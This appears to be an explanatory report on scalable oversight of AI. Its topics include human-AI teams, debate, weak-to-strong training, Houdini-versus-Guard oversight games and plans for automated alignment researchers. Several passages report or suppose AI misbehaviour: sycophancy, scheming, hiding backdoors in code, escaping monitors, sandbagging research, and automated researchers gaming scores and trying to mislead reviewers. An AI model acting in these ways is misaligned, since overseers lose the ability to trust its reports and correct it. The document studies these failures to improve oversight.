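Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise this expected utility. On one artificial dataset, a simple model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The results were much weaker on four real datasets covering lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility usually rose on these datasets, but the payoff calculated by counting right and wrong decisions fell on all four. For predicting deaths in hospital, for example, that payoff fell from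 0.8 to 0.765 with the simple model.

These experiments also used a formula in place of a real person. It assumed that the person always made the rational choice and trusted the AI's confidence completely, which real supervisors don't do. So although the argument that a less accurate model can be the better teammate is sound, the experiments don't show that developers can reliably build one.

The argument also doesn't support making a system weaker at everything. Model B helps because its mistakes fall in cases where the person is already doing the work. Weakening a model overall would usually also add mistakes to the recommendations she accepts, and make her redo more of the rest. Designing for the team did tend to help more when the person was less accurate. On one of the lending datasets, the gain in expected utility was 0.013 with a perfect supervisor and 0.133 with one who was right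 80% of the time.

### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

A system might also be easier to work with if it solved problems the way its supervisor does. In the early 2010s, researchers tested this on air traffic controllers, who had often been reluctant to use automated advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gives early results, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in full.

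Sixteen experienced controllers first guided simulated aircraft without advice. Each controller completed 16 short runs, and each run contained two aircraft on course to come too close together. The researchers created these runs by rotating and relabelling four traffic scenarios, so each controller unknowingly solved each conflict four times. The researchers spent two weeks on analysis, and the controllers then returned for 16 more runs with what they believed was an automated adviser.

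Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solutions, and half showed a colleague's different solution to the same conflict, so no program was generating the advice. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and responded about a second faster to their own. They still rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases, or 25%. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives 61, or 23.8%.) Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

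In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They found that the controllers' consistency depended on how a solution was defined. Many kept to a general approach, such as steering one aircraft behind the other, but varied which aircraft they turned or in which direction. Some controllers in the first experiment may therefore have rejected a replay because they would have solved the conflict differently that day.

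The follow-up could not establish whether controllers also distrusted machines. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, whether the researchers attributed them to a person or to automation. Two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Nine trainees accepted solutions in their own style more often than solutions in a colleague's (77.8% against 66.7%), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

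These experiments measured acceptance but could not measure error detection, because the advice contained no errors. The colleagues' solutions were safe, and the researchers told the controllers that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so a controller who rejected a colleague's solution had not caught a mistake. In the earlier formula, advice in the controller's own style lowered f, the share of sound decisions that she overruled. That is a benefit, but an overseer also needs a high h, and a familiar style could lower that too. If a controller had a bad habit, a system that copied it would give her bad advice that looked right to her. Westin and colleagues accept that matching a person's style does not indicate the quality of a decision and may reproduce human errors.

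Acceptance rates can also be misleading. In the first experiment, controllers accepted 57.0% of suggestions in light traffic and 74.6% in heavy traffic. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure, so they may have accepted more of it because they scrutinized it less.

A later experiment with real machine-learning systems had less consistent results. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, gave 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden three kinds of advice: one matched to the individual, one matched to the group, and one that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for an optimal solution. Controllers agreed most with the optimal advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in a Swedish one. The personal models were based on only six solutions to each conflict, and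 most controllers had varied their solutions, so the models may not have captured individual styles very well.

The researchers expected controllers to accept more advice when they could see the reasons for it, but this did not happen. When a controller disliked the distance the system aimed to keep between aircraft, acceptance tended to fall with more information. The explanation had helped controllers notice that the system's preference differed from theirs and act on it. That is closer to what oversight requires, though a developer who wanted acceptance might see it as a failure.

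Language models can also appeal to people by agreeing with them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), sycophantic models take the user's side more often than other people do, yet users prefer them to less sycophantic models and trust them more. A company that tuned its system for user approval could therefore make it both more popular and harder to supervise.

### Experiments with language models

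An early experiment with a language model went against the pattern in the meta-analysis. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave non-experts hard exam questions and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The participants could chat with an assistant that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

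The conversation may explain the difference, because participants could ask for evidence and see whether the assistant contradicted itself, whereas supervisors in most earlier experiments saw a single recommendation. But the results come from only four people on each task, answering 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who outperformed the model unaided.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a later study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested sending people only the cases where they were likely to help. The cases came from 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

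The AI was unsure about 280 sentences, and on those the people's majority vote was better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement is modest because it depends on both the number of cases people see and their advantage on them:

gain = (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

Giving raters search results and quotations that the AI had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence worked less well at first, because they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help reduced it.

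The approach worked less well on a broader set of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority vote of people recruited online was correct on 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the model and the people by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

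People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so people could not use its confidence to identify those questions. A more accurate model would probably leave fewer questions that only people get right.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Reporting only the final score would have made them look like better overseers, although they had become little better at catching errors.

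The researchers also had the model split questions into smaller parts and send the doubtful parts to people. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether someone in it was being deceptive. Splitting a task into parts that people can check is therefore not enough if nobody receives the part that contains the problem.

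Specialists might do better than the people in these experiments, most of whom had no special expertise, but specialists also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable, since nobody has time to read everything an agent writes. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a test covers only what its author thought to check. A programmer who relies on plans and tests could therefore miss a fault that she would have recognised at once by reading the code.

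## Oversight games between models of unequal ability

Experiments with human supervisors are slow and cover a narrow range of ability. Language models vary widely in ability, so researchers can vary the overseer as well as the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the two widens.

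### Turning the gap into a probability

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game in which one player, called Houdini, tries to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each model plays both roles against the others and earns a separate Elo rating in each. The Elo formula used in chess then gives the Guard's chance of winning, which is 50% against an equally rated Houdini, 24% against one rated 200 points higher and 9% against one rated 400 points higher.

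These ratings measure skill at one game, but a developer may know only how capable the two models are in general. A second formula therefore links a model's general rating g to its rating in a game:

- game rating = minimum, if g is below a threshold g₁
- game rating = minimum + m × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- game rating = maximum, if g is above g₂

The slope m is the number of game points a model gains for each general point. Players on the lower plateau are too weak to play properly, like a toddler at a chessboard. Players on the upper plateau have nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

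The researchers checked this shape with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent's next move leaves 21 within reach. Language models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs all played about equally badly, stronger models' programs played better, and the improvement stopped once models found the perfect strategy.

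In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems. A checker's own problem-solving ability made little difference on easy problems, helped steadily on medium ones and had limited benefit on hard ones. Mistakes were harder to detect when a stronger model had written the answer.

### Which side gains from extra ability

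Engels and colleagues used four games that imitate different oversight problems.

| Game | What happens | Who gained more from extra ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One of six players secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify the culprit by discussion and vote | Guards |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, the Guard, picks one | Guards |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard reviews the program | Houdinis |
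| Wargames | In a simulated company, an AI system tries to escape and a monitor tries to prevent it, while a third model narrates | Guards |

In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did barely better than weaker ones. The researchers expected this in Debate, because the two debaters work against each other. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, judges' ratings were mostly flat across ability levels. Each set had only 20 questions.

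Backdoor Code was the most worrying game, but less worrying than its slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot. Guards also started with a large advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis could not win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards.

Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees does.

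### Nested oversight

A developer could oversee a much stronger model in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the second model oversees a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final model is 500 general points above the first overseer but only 300 points ahead in the game. A Houdini with the same general ability as its Guard would then be 200 points behind in the game. If the developer divides the climb into n equal steps, Houdini's lead in each game is 500/n − 200, and by the Elo formula the chance that every step succeeds is

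[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]^n

| Steps | Houdini's lead in each game | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Smaller steps help because each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own ability. But a Guard facing an equal wins only 76% of the time in this game, so no step can have a higher success rate than that. Every step has to succeed, and with more than two steps, the improvement at each step no longer makes up for the extra chance of failure.

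A chain helps much more in a game that strongly favours Guards. If Guards have a 1,000-point advantage at equal ability and the final model is 1,500 general points above the first overseer, oversight succeeds about 5% of the time in a single step and about 92% of the time in a chain of five. In a game that favours Houdinis at equal ability, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. With a 200-point Houdini advantage and the same 500-point gap, it falls from 1.7% in one step to 0.5% in two.

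### What the estimates mean

Engels and colleagues then applied this arithmetic to the slopes they had measured. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. No game offers a success rate that anyone would accept for a dangerous system.

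These figures are also extrapolations. The general ratings of the models in the study ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested. The estimates are too optimistic if Guards stop improving first and too pessimistic if Houdinis do.

The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. A model can get a higher rating by being friendlier without getting better at finding faults in code. Engels and colleagues accept that the ratings are imperfect and suggest that this explains some odd results among the weaker models in the counting game.

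The games are much simpler than the work they represent. A model that describes a clever escape in a story might be unable to carry it out, and many of the hidden faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. The Houdinis were also instructed to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might act differently. The results are better evidence about which side benefits from extra ability in a given game than about how often a real system would escape its overseers.

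Multiplying the chances of success at several steps assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues point out that errors could build up or partly cancel out. In the two-step example, suppose a quarter of the models that pass the first check are unreliable in a way the Guard missed, and they always fail as overseers. The chance of success then falls from 18% to about 14%. This possibility is hard to dismiss, because winning a single game is weak evidence that a model is fit to be the next Guard.

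### Debate with weak judges

Proponents of debate hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it when an opponent points it out. Early results were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), strong models argued for answers to questions about a text that the judges could not see. Weaker models acting as judges answered 48% correctly on their own, 54% after hearing from a single adviser and 76% after a debate. Human judges also did best with debate. More persuasive models made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in the single-adviser setting.

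But those judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps judges who lack ability. The main debates were between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then a leading Google model. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science.

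When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, and it gained nothing even when the debaters had a text it could not see. This fits the lower plateau in Engels and colleagues' formula, since a judge needs some ability before an argument can help.

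When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When the adviser had to debate an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more correct ones. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate overall, so a wider gap in ability between debaters and judges did not in itself make judging harder.

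Experiments with newer models show more clearly when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this with a version without a critic, in which the proposer defended its solution. The last column of this table shows the change in a score out of 100 that weights judging correct and incorrect solutions equally.

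| Strong model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Effect of adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

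The effects in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. The two pairs with the widest gaps in solving ability benefited about as much as any other pair, so a wide gap did not prevent useful oversight. But the gaps are hard to compare because the puzzles were in a different field from the programming problems.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the arguments it was given. Where debate helped, further rounds of argument after the first criticism changed almost nothing.

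Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Both tasks also had answers that software could check, so it is uncertain whether a critic would help as much with a research plan or an essay.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by supplying the answers it trains on. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that a model about as capable as GPT-4 could learn from the flawed answers of one about as capable as GPT-2 and do much better than its teacher. The student can do this because it has already learned a lot in its initial training, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do.

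Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. AI agents that searched for better methods recovered 97%. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another that relied on the student's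 existing knowledge failed on programming, where the student knew less.

The result did not carry over to a larger system. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. The agents could also have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, but nobody would have such answers for a task beyond human ability.

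A teacher's consistent mistakes are harder for a student to overcome than random ones. A student can still learn what spam looks like from a teacher that mislabels one email in ten at random, but if the teacher marks every message from a small bank as spam, the student may learn that rule instead. In the mathematical model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the teacher's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites evidence that too many labels can wipe out the gain, even when the student is far more capable than the teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using the strong model's internal activity to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust.

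A change of data can hurt a model's performance more than a weak teacher does. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict people's preferences and then tested them on new kinds of data. The best method matched the ceiling on familiar data but fell 5.45 points short on unfamiliar data. A strong model trained on correct labels for the original data also fell 5.22 points short there, so the change of data caused almost all of the best method's shortfall. Other methods fell between 6.3 and 8.1 points short.

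These experiments show that a weak supervisor can draw out the abilities of a stronger model that has no reason to mislead it. Catching a Houdini, a model that tries to evade oversight, is a different problem.

### Getting help or holding the system back

An overseer need not decide every case. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a weak checker that can accept an answer, reject it or send it to a stronger checker that uses more resources. This works only if the weak checker's confidence helps distinguish the answers it can judge from those it should send on. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are correct and the checker gives each of them a 70% chance of being correct. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't indicate which answers to send on.

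A developer can also make the system act more cautiously when its overseers are uneasy. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with a programming agent that sometimes had secret instructions to do harm. Ten copies of a weaker model scored three proposed solutions to each problem, one of which was a minimal solution known to be safe. The method then chose the proposal with the highest

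usefulness − λ × difference between its scores and the safe proposal's

λ increased after each harmful choice, making the method more cautious, and fell slightly after each harmless one. The rate of harmful choices stayed close to whatever target the researchers set, even though the overseers were weaker than the agent and did not know what to look for.

When the target allowed harm in about one case in 20, the system solved roughly half as many problems as the agent did without oversight, and only slightly more than the minimal solutions would have solved. The method also requires feedback after each choice on whether it was harmful. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, where there may be no chance to learn from the first mistake.

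### How wide a gap to allow

Engels and colleagues' formulas can be rearranged to give the widest gap that meets a chosen standard. Let p be the required chance of success, a the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and m Houdini's slope. For a single step, away from the plateaus:

widest general gap = (a − 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))) ÷ m

With a slope of 1, this gives:

| Required chance of success | Guard's advantage of 200 | Guard's advantage of 600 | Guard's advantage of 1,000 |
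|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 90% | −182 | 218 | 618 |
| 99% | −598 | −198 | 202 |

A negative number means the system must be weaker than its overseer. The same overseer could therefore supervise a much stronger system on one task and need a weaker one on another. If Houdini's slope is close to zero, as in Debate, making the system stronger hardly affects the result, which depends almost entirely on the judge.

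The success rate required in each round depends on how many times oversight has to work. For a 90% chance of no failures in 100 independent rounds, the Guard must win each round with a probability of about 99.9%, which requires a lead of about 1,200 Elo points in the game.

The safe gap also depends on the overseer's own level. In Mafia, Guards gain more than Houdinis from extra ability, so a stronger overseer could safely accept a wider gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, so the safe gap shrinks as overseers get stronger. If real oversight resembled Backdoor Code, a rule that kept every system within 200 points of its overseer would become less safe with each generation.

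## The plan for a roughly human-level alignment researcher

An overseer could get help from AI systems that do research on oversight, if she can trust their research. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a safety team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build such a system. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

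The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It would then run that system with vast amounts of computing power and use the resulting research to align successively stronger systems.

### Why OpenAI aimed for human level

OpenAI trained its models partly on people's judgements of their answers. It expected this to stop working for systems much smarter than people, because nobody could judge the answers reliably. The kind of research people already do is easier to supervise, since researchers routinely read and criticise one another's work.

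In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview recorded soon after the announcement, Leike told Daniel Filan that he expected a roughly human-level system could do difficult research without doing it "crazily differently than humans would". The team could therefore extend existing training methods instead of inventing entirely new ones. It would use computing power to increase the amount of research done. If AI began to improve very quickly, Leike wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

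He said the team wanted a useful researcher it could trust, rather than the most capable one it could build. For example, it might divide research into small tasks and train the system on people's judgements of each step, even if training on final results would produce a stronger system. A company selling a chatbot might lose customers by giving up performance this way, but an automated alignment researcher has no customers to lose, and the alternative is to hire more people, which is slow.

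Filan doubted that small tasks would be enough, because a researcher has to understand what the whole project is for to choose the next experiment well. Leike replied that the team could describe the larger goal in the system's instructions and have people judge whether each suggestion looked promising, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. This avoids training a system to pursue distant goals, but the research can then go wrong wherever people misjudge what is promising.

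### Handing over one task at a time

Leike did not expect any system to match a person at everything. Language models in 2023 knew more facts than anyone but were poor at arithmetic. He therefore imagined handing over one kind of task after another, while people concentrated on what was left. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the work, because the remainder limits the total:

output compared with people alone = 1 ÷ share of the work people still do

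If people still do 1% of the work, output can rise 100-fold, and at 0.1% it can rise 1,000-fold. But this leaves out the time people spend on review. If h is the share they still do and r is the time needed to review a task, as a fraction of the time needed to do it by hand, then:

output compared with people alone = 1 ÷ (h + r × (1 − h))

If reviewing work takes people a twentieth as long as doing it, automating 99% of the work raises output about 17-fold, and automating 99.9% raises it only about 20-fold. Running thousands of fast copies of an AI system can't raise output further unless people review a smaller share of the work or get help reviewing it. Leike accepted that people could not look at everything and would miss important bugs, so his plan relied on AI systems to help them.

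Because an AI system's abilities are uneven, it is also unclear which of them "human-level" should limit. Leike worried about a system that could lie coherently, break through security to copy itself elsewhere, or persuade an engineer to release it, but not about one that knew more facts than any person. He proposed measuring the dangerous abilities separately and comparing them with how much the system helped with research. In effect, he wanted a system that was good at research but bad at deception and escape.

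### The window between useful and dangerous

Such a profile may be impossible. Filan raised the objection with Leike that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that a system with those abilities might already be dangerous. If so, people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely ask the system for help. Leike answered that nobody knew what order these skills would appear in as models grew, so developers would have to measure them.

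In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a higher target than "roughly human-level": a system that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Making this system safe is probably much easier than making a superintelligence safe. It can't be harder, he argued, because a safe superintelligence would itself meet the description.

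Carlsmith also expects that any system able to take control from people could do alignment research at the level of top experts. If he is right, AI systems will be able to do this research no later than they are able to take control. But the two abilities might arrive at almost the same time, and a system that can do the research might deliberately do it badly.

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which systems can't do catastrophic harm but people can still get a lot of good research from them. Developers can widen it with better security, which keeps a more capable system from doing harm, and with better ways of checking research, which let people use a system they don't fully trust. Carlsmith also considers getting research from systems that are scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals), as long as people can check the work very thoroughly. He calls this very dangerous and would look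 for another plan first.

### A capabilities researcher as well

A system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more powerful, since both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Leike accepted this but thought it would take time to matter. Training a major new model takes months, and researchers could use the existing system in the meantime. He also thought alignment research would gain more than capabilities research because far fewer people worked on it.

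That last point depends on how a company divides its computing power. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each group gets 10,000 automated researchers, the totals are 10,100 and 11,000, so the groups are almost equal. If each group instead becomes ten times as large, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000, and alignment still has a tenth as many researchers as capabilities. A company under commercial pressure might give alignment an even smaller share.

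Alignment research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is more difficult to measure than capability, partly because a system may hide its misbehaviour. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities research has similar difficulties. A system that flatters its users could give a company a bad plan for building stronger AI, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem.

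OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's goal as an automated researcher for both deep learning and alignment, and notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

### Checking the research or trusting the researcher

Leike's plan assumes that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. A reader can often recognise a good idea in a paper that she could not have written. AI critics can also help by pointing out flaws, as they do in debate.

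Filan worried that training might produce critics whose objections merely sounded good to people. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed a way to measure it. Researchers plant flaws in good work, then train one copy of a model to tell the flawed versions from the originals and ask another copy to write criticism. If the first copy detects 90% of the flaws and the second mentions only 60%, the model can recognise many problems that it doesn't report. The test doesn't require an expert who knows the right answer to the original task, but it depends on the planted flaws resembling the ones that matter.

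Carlsmith distinguishes between judging work by its content and by the process that produced it. Someone assessing a physics textbook could check its claims, or she could find out who wrote it and how. People usually do both. When a researcher reads a colleague's paper, she also knows that he was probably trying to get the right answer. She has less reason to believe this about an AI system, so the checking that is enough for a person's paper may not be enough for an identical one from a machine. Keeping the system at human level makes its papers easier to read, but doesn't give her more reason to believe it was trying to get the right answer.

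How well people can judge the content depends on the kind of research:

| Kind of research | Example | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurement | Making a model flatter its users less often | They run the test again |
| Empirical | Finding out why a model deceives people | They run further experiments and compare predictions with results |
| Conceptual | Deciding whether a safety argument has overlooked a danger | They think about it and argue |

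Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where even human experts persistently disagree. He would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to improve AI critics, tools for examining a model's internals, and other methods for checking everything else. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce the expert-level system without major conceptual advances. Someone would still have to decide whether the evidence made a convincing case that the system was safe.

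### Mistakes that nobody intends

That final decision could go wrong even if every automated researcher were honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that a large body of plausible research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe.

One danger is treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose a company has three tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss the model only 0.1% of the time. If they share a false assumption and always fail together, all three miss it 10% of the time. A company that wrongly assumed independence could report every test result accurately and still underestimate the chance of missing a scheming model by a factor of 100.

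Copies of one model have the same training and parameters, so a thousand copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Human researchers also share assumptions, but not to this extent. Training on human approval could also remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes would look strange to a person. For example, an automated researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it was being tested.

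In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They don't estimate how often this would happen, and a company that released each system gradually might still catch some errors in time. But their argument shows that keeping researchers honest and near human level would not be enough to make their combined conclusions reliable.

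### From the Superalignment team to a "research intern"

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. The four-year plan had run for less than a year, so its failure to produce an automated researcher is weak evidence about whether the approach could work. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued to work on alignment there.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

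All the evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own staff. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

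OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that people were still steering much of the longer work, though supplying a missing file is a very different intervention from catching a serious mistake.

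### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested something closer to the original plan. Chen and Kirchner were at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the automated researchers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so this is also a company's account of its own technology. The team has published its code and tests.

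The study covered ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each one, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small, openly available models. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers then scored the trained model on three to five tests by how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

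share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. For example, in two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

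Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that machines can try many reasonable ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a person.

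People chose the goals and the tests, but other copies of Claude did most of the routine review. One copy read each program before it ran and enforced the rules, and another checked that the program matched a short paper describing the method. The automated researchers had to write this paper before seeing any results, which made it harder for them to invent an explanation afterwards. A person could read the papers, but there were far too many methods for people to rerun them all.

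Claude also searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer. These are only the cases Claude found, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher more determined to cheat could be harder to catch.

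In an early test of the plan's next step, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for using one generation to align the next. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten known failures.

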